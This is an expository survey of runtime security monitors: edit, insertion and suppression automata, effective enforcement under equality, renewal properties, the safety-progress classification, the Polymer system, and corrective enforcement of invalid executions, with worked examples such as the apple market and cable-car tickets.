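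An edit automaton can precisely enforce no more than an insertion automaton. Both can precisely enforce P if and only if there is a computable function γₚ such that, for every invalid prefix σ of an execution in Σ, one of these conditions holds:

1. Every continuation of σ in Σ is invalid.
2. The program cannot stop at σ, and σ;γₚ(σ) is valid.

In the second case, the automaton can accept an invalid prefix because it has a valid ending ready and will get another chance to act. If the program's next action would make the execution impossible to repair, the automaton inserts the ending and halts the program.

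The simulation shows only that an insertion automaton exists, and searching for a valid ending may take too long to be practical. Bauer and colleagues note that suppression automata remain useful in such cases. They also compare automata by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the input into the output. Each suppressed action adds one to the distance, but an insertion automaton that replaces the rest of an execution may produce an output very different from the input. Ligatti and colleagues' 2003 report does not use this measure.

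We can often make a system nonuniform. Bauer and colleagues propose rewriting a program so that it issues a special stop action just before it exits, which always gives the monitor a chance to act before the program ends. A program stuck in a loop might never reach that point, so they add a timeout that has the same effect as stop. With these signals, an insertion automaton can enforce many rules that require a program to release a resource within some limit. It inserts the release if the program reaches the limit, stops or times out without releasing the resource.

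The 2002 paper concluded that monitors need program analysis or rewriting to enforce anything beyond safety properties. This conclusion depended on precise enforcement.

### Logins and cable cars

Under effective enforcement, automata can enforce more than safety properties, even on uniform systems. Ligatti and colleagues give one example that requires suppression and another that requires insertion.

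The first concerns a system with two login actions, ulogin (unauthenticated) and alogin (authenticated). The policy requires anyone who logs in to use an authenticated login. An unauthenticated login is harmless if an authenticated one follows, since the pair is equivalent to the authenticated login alone (ulogin;alogin ≅ alogin). But two authenticated logins are not equivalent to one.

A suppression automaton drops every ulogin. If the program then attempts alogin, the output is equivalent to the input. If it does not, the output contains no login, which is also valid.

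An insertion automaton can't enforce the policy. Suppose the program attempts ulogin. If the automaton accepts it, the program may stop there, which leaves an invalid output. If the automaton halts the program, it may prevent a valid ulogin;alogin, and that sequence is not equivalent to doing nothing. The remaining option is to insert alogin. But if the program then attempts its own alogin, the automaton cannot drop that action and continue. It must either accept the action, which produces two authenticated logins where the program needed one, or halt the program, which loses any later logins.

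The other example is a ticket policy for San Francisco cable cars. A passenger who boards must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding, and may board only once. Showing a ticket twice is redundant but allowed. An insertion automaton enforces the policy by inserting "show driver" whenever a passenger boards without having shown a ticket. It halts if the passenger tries to board again.

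| Input | Valid? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| show conductor; board | yes | show conductor; board |
| board; show conductor | yes | show driver; board; show conductor |
| board | no | show driver; board |
| board; board | no | show driver; board |

In the second row, the passenger shows the ticket twice. The output still counts as equivalent to the input because showing it again makes no difference.

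A suppression automaton has no good response to the action "board". If it accepts the action, the passenger may never show a ticket. If it suppresses the action or halts, the execution "board; show driver" becomes either "show driver" or nothing, and neither is equivalent to boarding with a ticket.

Neither suppression automata nor insertion automata are more powerful than the other as effective enforcers. Suppression works when an action may be bad and is unnecessary in every valid execution, and insertion works when a required action can safely happen twice. Truncation automata are weaker than both because they cannot enforce either policy.

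The cable-car automaton also assumes that the monitor can perform the action it inserts, but the monitor cannot make a passenger show a ticket if the passenger has none. In an example from Bauer and colleagues, two parties must exchange signed documents. Once one party has signed, the monitor may be unable to make the other sign, and it cannot forge the signature without that party's private key. Their small policy language therefore separates internal actions, which the monitor controls, from external actions, which it can neither suppress nor insert.

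Ligatti and colleagues also state exactly which properties each automaton can effectively enforce. For suppression automata, the condition is that a computable function ω* exists that maps valid executions to equivalent ones and invalid executions to valid ones. The function must also build its output one action at a time:

- ω*(·) = ·
- ω*(σ;a) is either ω*(σ);a or ω*(σ)

The condition for insertion automata is similar, except that the function may add a finite sequence of actions at each step and may drop an action only if it outputs nothing afterwards. These conditions are exact, but they nearly restate what the automata do. They are harder to apply to a given policy than the definition of safety, which only requires checking whether some continuation could repair a violation.

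### Holding actions back

The login and cable-car automata rely on a loose equivalence relation. Effective enforcement also lets a monitor change the timing of actions, which is useful even if its output must be identical to the input whenever the input is valid.

In the earlier example, a program may send both parts of a two-part message or neither, and then does nothing more, so only · and a;a are valid. An insertion automaton can enforce this property by outputting a;a as soon as the program attempts the first a, then halting the program at its next action.

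Insertion alone fails if the program may send any number of two-part messages, so that an execution is valid if it consists of an even number of a's. After the insertion automaton has output a;a in response to the first a, it cannot drop the program's second a and continue. If it halts the program there, it cuts off any later messages. Suppression alone also fails, because a suppression automaton cannot restore the first a after dropping it.

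An edit automaton can enforce this property by holding back the first part of each message until the program attempts the second. It needs three states. The table shows how it processes the input a;a.

| State | Input left | Step | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ (nothing held) | a;a | suppresses a and moves to q₁ | · |
| q₁ (one part held) | a | inserts a and moves to q₂ | a |
| q₂ (held part sent) | a | accepts a and returns to q₀ | a |

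The total output is a;a, the same as the input. If the program stops halfway through a message, the automaton is in q₁ and has not output the unfinished part. In all three states, it halts the program if any other action occurs.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that the same method lets edit automata effectively enforce every property that their model allows, on both uniform and nonuniform systems. The automaton records the actions the program has attempted and those it is holding back. When the program attempts an action a, the automaton tests whether the whole execution up to and including a is valid. If not, it suppresses a and adds it to the held actions. If so, it inserts all the held actions followed by a, and then suppresses the program's own a, which it has already output. The output is always the longest valid prefix of the input. For a valid input, this is the input itself, so the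 proof holds even if ≅ is equality.

The theorem assumes that every execution is finite. Ligatti and colleagues justified this in 2003 by observing that even web servers and operating systems eventually stop. They later extended the model to infinite executions, where edit automata can no longer enforce every property.

The 2005 journal version of the report keeps the theorem. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, used the theorem's proof to construct an automaton for the report's main example, a market in which buyers may pay before or after taking apples. Their automaton's output differed from that of the journal version's automaton on some invalid executions, which effective enforcement permits.

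The construction has practical limits even if every execution is finite. The general automaton stores the program's whole history, although particular policies may need far less, as the three-state automaton shows. A more serious limit is that the program must be able to continue while the monitor holds its actions back. If a program asks to read a file and uses the contents to decide what to do next, the monitor cannot hold back the read until the execution becomes valid, because the program will wait for the contents and attempt nothing further. The model does not capture this problem because it fixes the sequence of attempted actions in advance. Precise enforcement avoids the problem by requiring the monitor to output each valid action immediately.

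### Running two edit automata in sequence

Bauer and colleagues point out that when two edit automata run in sequence, the second may insert actions that violate the first one's policy. The pair can therefore fail to enforce both policies, whereas two halting monitors in sequence enforce both.

Suppose one monitor enforces Schneider's rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file, and halts any program that tries. A second policy requires any program that reads a file to send a notice to an auditor, either before or after the read. Its monitor responds to a read without an earlier notice by outputting FileRead;Send. Each monitor is sound for its own policy. Now let the program attempt FileRead:

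- If the auditing monitor runs second, the first monitor accepts the read and the auditing monitor outputs FileRead;Send, which breaks the rule against sending after a read.
- If the auditing monitor runs first, the other monitor accepts FileRead and then halts the program at Send, so the auditor never receives a notice.

The two policies are compatible, because Send;FileRead satisfies both. A single edit automaton could enforce both by sending the notice before the read, but chaining the two separate monitors does not produce this output in either order.

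Two edit automata can safely run in sequence if they operate on separate sets of actions. For other cases, Bauer and colleagues were considering a static analysis of the automata's definitions to determine whether two automata can be combined safely. Without such a check, Schneider's advice to write a policy as a collection of small automata does not apply to monitors that edit, and someone has to verify the combined output against all the policies.

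## Which properties beyond safety can an edit automaton enforce?

When every execution is finite, an edit automaton can effectively enforce any decidable property that allows the empty execution, by holding actions back until the input becomes valid. The theorem covers both "the program releases everything it acquires" and "the program never opens the payroll file", so it does little to distinguish the two rules.

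This result depends on leaving out infinite executions. A web server that runs indefinitely has no last action, so a monitor that waits for the input to become valid may wait forever. In 2005, Ligatti and colleagues acknowledged that their earlier model, in which every program terminates, did not accurately describe real systems. The model also prevented any comparison with safety and liveness, whose definitions cover infinite executions. Ligatti and colleagues extended the theory to executions of any length the same year and developed it further in a journal article, *Run-Time Enforcement of Nonsafety Policies* (2009).

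### Output that never ends

The 2005 edit automaton has a single transition function:

δ: Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·})

Given the current state and the program's next attempted action, δ returns a new state and either one action to insert or the symbol ·, which suppresses the attempted action. Accepting an action and halting the program are now combinations of these two steps. Because an insertion does not consume the attempted action, an automaton can insert actions forever without processing any more of the program's input. The 2003 definitions ruled this out by requiring the automaton to finish processing its input after finitely many steps.

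An automaton that runs forever has no final output, so Ligatti and colleagues define its output as a limit. The automaton transforms σ into τ if

1. everything it has output at any point is a prefix of τ, and
2. it eventually outputs every finite prefix of τ.

Under this definition, the automaton may delay an action for any finite time, but an action that it holds back forever is not part of τ. The other requirements for effective enforcement are unchanged.

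### Why equivalence has to mean equality

The main constraint on the equivalence relation ≅ is that no valid execution may be equivalent to an invalid one. The 2009 article proves that this constraint is too permissive, because for any decidable property that allows the empty execution, there is some equivalence relation under which a monitor can enforce it.

To see why, suppose two executions are equivalent whenever both are valid or both are invalid. This relation meets the constraint. A monitor that suppresses every action of every program always outputs the empty execution, which is valid and therefore equivalent to every valid input. The monitor thus enforces the property, whatever the property is. For example, it enforces the rule that a program must eventually stop, and a program that prints a report and stops counts as having kept its meaning even though the monitor suppresses the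 report.

To rule out such cases, Ligatti and colleagues concentrate on the strictest relation, in which two executions are equivalent only if they are the same sequence of actions. They call enforcement under this relation effective₌ enforcement. Identical executions are equivalent under every relation, so an automaton that enforces a property under equality also enforces it under any looser relation. Results about equality therefore give a lower bound on what edit automata can enforce in practice.

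They also tried to describe exactly which properties edit automata can enforce under an arbitrary relation, but found this difficult. Their theorem for that case encodes the automaton as a recursive function from input to output and requires the function's output to be sound and transparent, which nearly repeats the definition.

### Renewal properties

Under equality, the properties that edit automata can enforce are, with one small exception, those that Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, or renewal properties for short. A property P is a renewal property if, for every infinite execution σ,

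P(σ) ⇔ {σ′ ≼ σ | P(σ′)} is an infinite set

That is, an infinite execution is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid. An equivalent form avoids counting:

P(σ) ⇔ ∀σ′ ≼ σ: ∃τ ≼ σ: σ′ ≼ τ ∧ P(τ)

Here σ′ and τ are finite. A valid infinite execution has infinitely many valid prefixes, but its prefixes may alternate between valid and invalid forever.

Under this definition, a policy writer can choose freely which finite executions are valid, and that choice determines which infinite executions are valid. If a system has only finite executions, every property is a renewal property, which explains the earlier theorem.

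One such rule is that a program must never open a file and must always eventually log out. A finite execution satisfies this rule if it contains no open and is either empty or ends with logout. An infinite execution satisfies it if it contains no open and infinitely many logouts. Each of those logouts ends a valid prefix, so a valid infinite execution has infinitely many valid prefixes. An invalid one has only finitely many, as the definition requires, because no prefix is valid after the program opens a file or logs out for the last time.

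This rule is not a safety property, because an execution consisting of a single send is invalid but becomes valid once the program logs out. It is not a liveness property either, because nothing can repair an execution after the program opens a file.

### Withholding and releasing actions

The automaton for finite executions also enforces renewal properties. It withholds actions while the input so far is invalid and releases them when the input becomes valid. The table traces it on two inputs for the logout rule: a valid one, send;send;logout followed by send;logout repeated forever, and an invalid one, send;logout;send;open;logout.

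| Input | Attempted action | Input so far valid? | Output at this step | Actions held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | send | no | · | send |
| Valid | send | no | · | send;send |
| Valid | logout | yes | send;send;logout | none |
| Valid | send | no | · | send |
| Valid | logout | yes | send;logout | none |
| Invalid | send | no | · | send |
| Invalid | logout | yes | send;logout | none |
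| Invalid | send | no | · | send |
| Invalid | open | no | · | send;open |
| Invalid | logout | no | · | send;open;logout |

After each action, the automaton has output the longest valid prefix of the input so far. On the valid input, every action belongs to some valid prefix, so the automaton releases each one after finitely many steps, and its output in the limit is the whole infinite input. On an invalid infinite input, the automaton outputs only the last valid prefix. In the table, this prefix is send;logout. The second send is lost although it was harmless, because the definition of enforcement does not require the automaton to preserve the good parts of an invalid input.

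Ligatti and colleagues proved from this construction that some edit automaton enforces P under equality if

1. P is a renewal property,
2. P(·) holds, and
3. an algorithm decides P(σ) for every finite execution σ.

The third condition does not mention infinite executions because the automaton tests only finite ones. The automaton never has to determine whether the program will later log out.

### Which properties are renewal properties?

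Every safety property is a renewal property. If an infinite execution satisfies a safety property, so do all of its infinitely many prefixes. If it violates the property, it has some finite prefix that no extension can make valid, so only the finitely many shorter prefixes can be valid. Edit automata can therefore enforce every property that truncation automata can.

Some liveness properties are also renewal properties. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property because any finite execution can still satisfy the rule by adding an audit. It is also a renewal property because if an infinite execution contains an audit, every prefix from that point on is valid, and if it never contains one, only the empty prefix is valid.

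Another example is the rule that a user may obtain credentials any number of times and then log in, and may repeat this indefinitely, but may never log in as root, the account with full control of the system. The rule is not a safety property, because an execution in which the user has obtained credentials but not yet logged in is invalid until a login repairs it, and it is not a liveness property, because nothing can repair a root login. On a system with no action for logging in as root, the same rule becomes a liveness property. It is a renewal property on both systems, because every permitted login completes a valid prefix.

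Logging in repeatedly is a special case of a transactional property, in which a valid execution is a sequence of complete transactions. Ligatti and colleagues state that every such property is a renewal property. This holds if a monitor can recognise the end of a transaction, but it can fail if one valid transaction is the beginning of another. Suppose a transaction is one open followed by any finite number of writes. In an execution of one open followed by writes forever, every finite prefix is a sequence of complete transactions, but the whole execution is not, because its only transaction never ends.

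The table shows how several properties fit into the three classes. Ligatti and colleagues classify most of these themselves.

| Property | Safety? | Liveness? | Renewal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the payroll file | yes | no | yes |
| Eventually audit | no | yes | yes |
| Obtain credentials and log in, never as root | no | no | yes |
| The same rule on a system without root logins | no | yes | yes |
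| Always eventually log out, never open a file | no | no | yes |
| Terminate | no | yes | no |
| Never terminate | no | yes | no |
| Eventually release every resource (two or more resources) | no | yes | no |
| Terminate and never access private files | no | no | no |
| Allow everything | yes | yes | yes |

### Termination, nontermination and release of resources

Termination fails the definition because an infinite execution violates termination even though all its finite prefixes are valid. The program may stop after any action, so a monitor under equality must have output the whole input by then. If the program never stops, the monitor's output is also infinite, which violates termination. To prevent this, the monitor would have to cut the program off at some step, but it would then also cut off programs that were about to finish.

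Nontermination has the opposite problem, because an infinite execution satisfies it although none of its finite prefixes do. A monitor that withholds actions until the input becomes valid would withhold them forever. If it releases them earlier, the program may stop, leaving a finite output that violates the property. No monitor can enforce the property on a program that attempts nothing, since the empty execution violates it.

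The rule that every resource a program opens must eventually be closed is closer to what engineers want. Let oᵢ stand for opening resource i and cᵢ for closing it, and consider the infinite execution

o1; o2; c1; o3; c2; o4; c3; …

The program closes every resource, so the execution is valid. But it always opens the next resource before it closes the previous one. After the first action, at least one resource is open at every moment, so no prefix except the empty one is valid. The withholding automaton would therefore never release any part of this valid execution.

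The problem arises even with only two resources, because a program can produce o1;o2;c1;o1;c2;o2 and so on, again with at least one always open. With a single resource, the program has to close it before reopening it, and each close completes a valid prefix. The rule is then a renewal property, and an edit automaton can enforce it.

A deadline for closing each resource does not solve the problem if the rule also requires the program to close all of them before it stops. In the sequence above, the program closes each resource within three steps of opening it, but the monitor must still guard against the program stopping while a resource is open. If the program may stop with resources open, the deadline makes the rule a safety property.

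### Inserting the only possible continuation

An edit automaton can also enforce a few properties that are not renewal properties. One example is the property that a program either does nothing or performs start and then sends heartbeats forever. The infinite execution start;beat;beat;… is valid, but its only valid finite prefix is the empty one, so this is not a renewal property.

Once the program attempts start, the execution can be valid only if start is followed by beat forever. The automaton can therefore insert start and then insert beat forever, without examining any more of the program's actions. If the program would have sent heartbeats forever, the output is identical to the program's own sequence of actions. If it would have stopped or done something else, that sequence was invalid, and the output is still valid.

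The method fails if the program may choose between two signals at each step, because the automaton cannot compute which signal the program would have sent next. The exact boundary for edit automata under equality therefore extends the renewal properties by one case, in which an infinite execution σ may also be valid if σ is the only valid continuation of some finite prefix σ′ and the automaton can compute from σ′ that σ exists and what its actions are. The conditions on the empty execution and on decidability stay the same.

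Ligatti and colleagues believe this case adds little to what edit automata can enforce. The program has no influence over the output after its first action, so the monitor effectively replaces the program.

### What withholding costs

A real program may wait for a response to an action before it continues, so while the monitor withholds the action, it must give the program the response the action would have produced. Ligatti and colleagues call this feigning.

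A monitor can feign a write to a file. It reports success and keeps the data, and if the program later reads the file, the monitor returns the withheld data instead of the old contents on disk. A virtual machine can do this because it controls everything the program sees. Ed Felten pointed out to Ligatti and colleagues that databases use a similar technique, the intentions file, which holds a transaction's planned changes until the transaction is complete.

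A monitor cannot feign an action if the response has to come from outside its control. Suppose a program sends an email, waits for the reply and then uses it in a way that may break the policy. The monitor cannot withhold the email until it has checked what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. The formal model excludes this problem by assuming that the monitor has the same computational capabilities as the system that observes its output. Time-dependent actions are also a problem, since an order to buy shares may have a different effect if the monitor releases it an hour later. Ligatti and colleagues proposed extending the model with sets of actions that a monitor cannot suppress or cannot insert.

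Even if the monitor can feign every response, the delay may be unacceptable. Under the audit rule, a program that runs for a month before its audit has no effect on the outside world until then, and the monitor has to store all of the program's actions. If the program never performs the audit, all of that work is lost.

Releasing the actions is also risky, because the automaton inserts them one at a time. Suppose a cash machine must write a log entry before and after it dispenses money, and only the three actions together make a valid transaction. The monitor withholds the first entry and the payment until the program attempts the second entry, then releases all three. If the power fails after the payment, the machine has dispensed money without completing the log. The theorem does not cover this failure, because soundness applies to the automaton's whole output and the model assumes nothing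 interrupts a release. A database that keeps its intentions file on disk can finish applying the changes after a crash, but a cash machine may be unable to determine whether the customer already has the money.

The program will also attempt the second log entry only if the monitor has simulated a successful payment. If the cash dispenser then jams during the release, the log will record a payment that never took place.

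### Polymer

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker built Polymer, a language and system for enforcing policies on Java programs, and presented it in *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (2005). They used it in their 2009 article to show that practical monitors can enforce nonsafety policies.

A Polymer policy examines a program's security-relevant method calls and responds to each with a suggestion. It may suggest letting the call go ahead, running other code first, throwing an exception to the program, halting the program, or replacing the call with a return value that the policy supplies. Replacing the call lets a policy writer feign an action, since the program receives a result and continues although the call has not taken place. The writer still has to choose a result that the program will accept and have the policy perform the withheld action later.

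Polymer also reduces the problem of one edit automaton inserting an action that another forbids. Each policy makes a suggestion before it acts, so a combined policy can collect suggestions from several simpler policies and choose among them. Policy writers must still decide how to resolve conflicts, for example by giving one policy precedence over another.

### Renewal and the safety-progress classification

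The safety-progress classification, which Chang, Manna and Pnueli developed in the early 1990s, is an alternative to classifying properties by safety and liveness. It sorts properties of infinite executions by how often an execution's prefixes must belong to a chosen set ψ of finite executions. *What Can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (2012), by Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, uses this classification to describe what monitors can enforce.

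| Class | An infinite execution is valid if | Example | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all its prefixes are in ψ | never open the payroll file | yes |
| Guarantee | at least one prefix is in ψ | eventually audit | yes |
| Obligation | it satisfies a Boolean combination of safety and guarantee properties | never open the payroll file, or eventually audit | yes |
| Response | infinitely many prefixes are in ψ | always eventually log out | yes |
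| Persistence | all but finitely many prefixes are in ψ | eventually stop sending messages for good | not in general |
| Reactivity | it satisfies a Boolean combination of response and persistence properties | if the program logs in infinitely often, it audits infinitely often | not in general |

Falcone and colleagues found that the enforceable properties are the response properties, which include all safety, guarantee and obligation properties. If ψ is the set of valid finite executions, the condition for response is the same as the condition for renewal, so the two groups reached the same boundary, although their monitors differ. Falcone and colleagues use finite-state monitors with a memory, which can store the program's actions, release them later or halt the program. They output only actions that the program has attempted, so they cannot insert a continuation in advance.

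Edit automata cannot enforce some persistence properties, such as the rule that a program must eventually stop sending messages for good. Suppose this rule were a renewal property for some choice of valid finite executions. Any finite execution continued forever without sending is valid, so it has a valid prefix longer than the original execution. Stop at that prefix, add one send, and continue without sending until the next valid prefix. Repeating this forever produces an execution that breaks the rule with infinitely many sends yet has infinitely many valid prefixes, which contradicts the assumption. A monitor that released the program's actions at each of those prefixes would output the entire invalid execution.

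## What happens to executions that break the policy?

Soundness and transparency determine a monitor's output only for executions that obey the policy. When an execution breaks the policy, they require only that the monitor's output obey it. Two monitors can therefore enforce the same policy but handle the same violation very differently, even though people install monitors to deal with violations.

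Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime*, consider the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. Suppose a program opens and closes several files, then opens one more and never closes it. A sensible monitor would add the missing close, or drop the last open and any reads and writes that depend on it. But a monitor could also delete every operation on the properly closed files, or insert actions unrelated to anything the program did, and still be sound and transparent.

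When equivalence means equality, the monitor's output must be a prefix of any valid execution the program could still produce. Once no valid continuation remains, the monitor may output anything that keeps its total output valid.

### One policy and two monitors

Bauer and colleagues introduced the standard example in 2002. In a small market, take(n) means that a customer takes n apples, and pay(n) means that the customer pays for n apples. Every take(n) needs a matching pay(n). A customer who pays first may do other things, such as browse, before taking the apples, but one who takes apples first must pay immediately. The order within a purchase doesn't matter, so take(n);pay(n) is equivalent to pay(n);take(n).

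They drew an edit automaton for this policy by hand. It remembers at most one unfinished purchase:

| State | Next action | Output | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing pending | take(n) | · | n apples unpaid |
| nothing pending | pay(n) | · | n apples prepaid |
| nothing pending | any other action a | a | nothing pending |
| n apples unpaid | pay(n) | take(n);pay(n) | nothing pending |
| n apples unpaid | anything else | warn | nothing pending |
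| n apples prepaid | take(n) | take(n);pay(n) | nothing pending |
| n apples prepaid | a take of some other number, or any pay | · | nothing pending |
| n apples prepaid | any other action a | a | n apples prepaid |

The 2002 paper claimed only that this automaton enforces the market policy conservatively, but the 2005 journal version of *Edit Automata* claimed that it enforces the policy effectively. As an exercise, Bielova and Massacci tried to prove the 2005 claim with the article's own theorem, but could not. The theorem needs a test P that classifies every finite execution as valid or invalid, and the article describes the market policy only in English. Bielova and Massacci then wrote a test and used it to build the withhold-and-release automaton from the theorem's proof.

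Suppose a customer takes one apple, browses instead of paying, and then correctly pays for two apples and takes them. The two automata process this input as follows:

| Attempted action | Hand-drawn automaton's output | Constructed automaton's output | Actions that the constructed automaton holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| take(1) | · | · | take(1) |
| browse | warn | · | take(1);browse |
| pay(2) | · | · | take(1);browse;pay(2) |
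| take(2) | take(2);pay(2) | · | take(1);browse;pay(2);take(2) |

The hand-drawn automaton outputs warn;take(2);pay(2), and the constructed automaton outputs nothing. Both outputs are valid if the policy treats a warning as harmless. The constructed automaton cannot issue the warning, because it outputs only actions that the program has attempted. It would also block all later purchases, even correct ones, because no continuation of take(1);browse is valid.

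Neither output matches the English description, which Bielova and Massacci read as requiring warn;browse;pay(2);take(2). The hand-drawn automaton loses the browse because it uses up that action when it issues the warning. It does worse on pay(1);browse;pay(2);take(2);browse, for which it outputs browse;warn. The second payment makes it discard both payments, so it treats the two apples as unpaid and warns a customer who tried to pay for them. Bielova and Massacci list this input as unclear because the description doesn't specify whether a customer may start a second purchase before finishing the first.

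### Why the proof yields only one kind of monitor

Bielova and Massacci explained the mismatch by showing that the construction in the proof always produces automata of one special kind. They defined several classes of edit automata:

- A **late automaton** always outputs a prefix of its input. At every step, the actions it has output followed by the actions it is holding are exactly the input so far. The definition does not mention the policy, so the prefix may be invalid.
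- An **all-or-nothing automaton** is a late automaton that, at each step, either outputs everything it is holding together with the current action or outputs nothing.
- A **Ligatti automaton for P** is an all-or-nothing automaton whose output is always valid, and which releases everything as soon as the whole input is valid. It therefore always outputs the longest valid prefix of its input.
- A **late automaton for P** has to output a valid prefix of its input only when the input is valid. On invalid input it may output something else, such as a warning.

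The proof constructs Ligatti automata, but an edit automaton written by hand need not be one. The hand-drawn market automaton is not even a late automaton, because its output "warn" is not a prefix of anything the customer did.

Bielova and Massacci also state that the hand-drawn automaton enforces the policy under equality. This contradicts their own results, in which the automaton changes the input pay(1);take(1) to take(1);pay(1). It enforces the policy only under the looser equivalence that the example allows.

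They also define late precise enforcement, which requires a monitor to be sound, to reproduce valid inputs exactly, and to have output some prefix of the input at every step. They present it as looser than what a Ligatti automaton does, but the automaton they use to show the difference violates the definition, because it outputs nothing for the valid input take(1);pay(1). Under the definition, the output is always a valid prefix of the input, and valid inputs come out whole. By the time an input becomes invalid, the monitor has therefore already released the longest valid prefix, and it can release nothing more until the input is valid again. This is exactly how a Ligatti automaton behaves. A monitor that treats invalid executions differently must sometimes output something other than a prefix of what the program attempted.

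Generating a monitor from the policy avoids the gap between a policy and a hand-drawn monitor. Bielova and Massacci give an algorithm that does this for policies written as finite automata with accepting states. The monitor copies the policy's states and adds a queue. If an action leads to an accepting state, the monitor outputs the queue and the action. If it leads to any other state, the action joins the queue. If the policy has no transition for an action, the monitor enters a dead state and outputs nothing from then on. This monitor uses finitely many states and a queue, while the proof's construction uses infinitely many states, but both treat invalid executions the same way. Bielova and Massacci call this repair "amputation". They attribute it to the theory's representation of a policy as a test that classifies whole executions as valid or invalid, which doesn't specify how to fix an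 invalid one.

### When stopping everything is the wrong response

Cutting off the rest of an execution is reasonable if a violation suggests an attack. For example, Schneider's halting monitor stops a program that tries to send a message after reading a file, and the program's later messages should also be blocked. On safety properties, a Ligatti automaton gives the same output as a halting monitor.

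Blocking everything after a violation is much less reasonable if violations are ordinary mistakes. In *Towards Practical Enforcement Theories*, Bielova, Massacci and Micheletti (2009) give the example of a hospital that dispenses drugs under research protocols. If one doctor forgot to enter a protocol number, they write, a security automaton or even an edit automaton would stop all requests by all doctors for all drugs. This is true of the automaton constructed in the proof, but an edit automaton written by hand could refuse that one request and carry on. The harm also depends on treating all the hospital's activity as a single execution. A separate monitor for each request would block only the one with the missing number, but this works only if the rules never connect one request with another.

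### Removing only the faulty transactions

In *Iterative Enforcement by Suppression* (2012), Bielova and Massacci developed this idea for what they call iterative properties, in which a valid execution is a series of iterations, such as purchases or drug requests. Their monitor deletes the bad iterations and keeps the good ones. In the market example, such a monitor would drop the unpaid apple and output browse;pay(2);take(2).

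The drawback is that the monitor has to determine where each iteration begins and ends, which is hardest when the program is making mistakes. For example, take(1);pay(2);take(2) can be read in two ways. If pay(2) is a wrong payment for the first apple, it belongs to the faulty purchase, and take(2) begins a new one. If take(1) is a faulty purchase by itself, then pay(2);take(2) is a correct one. The hand-drawn automaton uses the first reading and outputs only a warning. Bielova and Massacci's 2008 table uses the second, so its expected output is pay(2);take(2). The rule that every take needs a payment does not determine which reading is right.

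The iterations must also be independent of each other. The rule against sending after a file read doesn't divide into iterations, because a single read makes every later send a violation.

### Similar inputs, similar outputs

Under another proposal, called predictability, an execution that is almost valid should produce nearly the same output as the valid execution it resembles. The idea is inspired by continuity in calculus, where a small change in a function's argument produces only a small change in its value.

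To make this exact, we need a measure of distance between executions. One option is the edit distance d that Bauer and colleagues used to compare automata. The textbook definition of continuity is useless with this measure, because edit distances are whole numbers, so any two executions less than one edit apart are identical. A useful requirement has to set explicit bounds. Writing E(σ) for the monitor's output on input σ, one version is

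∀ valid σ, ∀σ′: d(σ, σ′) ≤ δ ⇒ d(E(σ), E(σ′)) ≤ ε

where δ is at least 1 and neither δ nor ε depends on the length of the execution.

Suppose a customer takes an apple and then pays for it, a hundred times in a row, and both automata output all 200 actions. Now add one browse between the first take and its payment. The constructed automaton outputs nothing, which is 200 edits from its previous output. The hand-drawn automaton outputs a warning and then pairs each payment with the next apple the customer takes, which gives 99 purchases. That output is two edits from its previous one, and the distance would still be two with a thousand purchases.

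For some policies, however, a bound of this kind is incompatible with transparency. One example is the rule against sending after a file read on a uniform system, with equality as the equivalence relation. A run of a thousand sends is valid, so the monitor must output it unchanged. If a file read comes before those sends, the monitor has already output the read when the program attempts its first send, because a read alone is also a valid execution. After that, it cannot output any sends. One extra action in the input therefore removes a thousand actions from the output, and no transparent monitor can avoid this because it follows from the policy itself.

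The choice of distance also matters. Edit distance counts every action equally, so dropping a payment is as serious as dropping a browse.

### Keeping the valid part of an invalid execution

Khoury and Tawbi (2011), in *Corrective Enforcement of Security Policies*, require the monitor to preserve the essential behavior of every execution, including invalid ones. The output only has to approximate an invalid input, and an order on executions determines which approximations are acceptable. If σ ⊑ τ means that τ preserves everything essential in σ, the monitor's output τ for input σ must satisfy

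P(τ) ∧ σ ⊑ τ

For the market, we could let σ ⊑ τ hold whenever τ contains every completed purchase in σ. The table applies this order to the earlier input, take(1);browse;pay(2);take(2), which contains one completed purchase.

| Monitor's behavior | Output | Keeps the completed purchase? | Edits from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed automaton | · | no | 4 |
| Hand-drawn automaton | warn;take(2);pay(2) | yes | 3 |
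| English description, as Bielova and Massacci read it | warn;browse;pay(2);take(2) | yes | 1 |
| Suppress only the unpaid take | browse;pay(2);take(2) | yes | 1 |

The order excludes the constructed automaton but accepts the other three outputs. It does not protect the browse, because it depends only on purchases. It would accept a monitor that added purchases the customer never attempted, unless we required the output to contain no purchases beyond those in the input. For the file example at the start of this section, Taleb and colleagues suggest a similar constraint based on the number of files the program both opens and closes, so that a monitor cannot delete the correct pairs.

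Khoury and Tawbi also use their framework to compare monitors that enforce the same property. Taleb and colleagues explain that the order is independent of the policy, so the same policy can have different orders for different purposes. If a policy requires users to eventually give up any resource they acquire, a monitor could forcibly take the resource from one user and give it to another. One order could rank monitors by how equally they share the resource, and another by how little time they leave it idle.

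Someone has to choose the order ⊑, and a poor choice can undo the benefit of this flexibility. If σ ⊑ τ holds for every pair of executions, corrective enforcement requires only soundness. If it holds only when σ and τ are identical, no monitor can enforce a policy that some input violates.

### Choosing the cheapest correction

Even with a well-chosen order, several corrections may be acceptable. One way to choose among them is by numerical cost, much as a shield around a learned controller should interfere as little as possible. Taleb and colleagues describe work by Drábik and colleagues, who assign a cost to each action the monitor takes and look for the monitor with the best total. Their requirement covers both valid and invalid executions. Taleb and colleagues object that a fixed cost per action is too rigid, because the value of a correction may depend on its context. For example, dropping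 a browse might matter only if the customer was about to use the result.

Most of these proposals also leave the designer to build the monitor by hand and then prove that it is sound, transparent and optimal. Taleb and colleagues instead split the work into three parts:

1. One module generates every execution that the permitted changes could produce from the input.
2. Another discards those that violate the policy.
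3. The last ranks the remaining executions by a user-supplied order, which they call an enforcement preorder, and outputs the best one.

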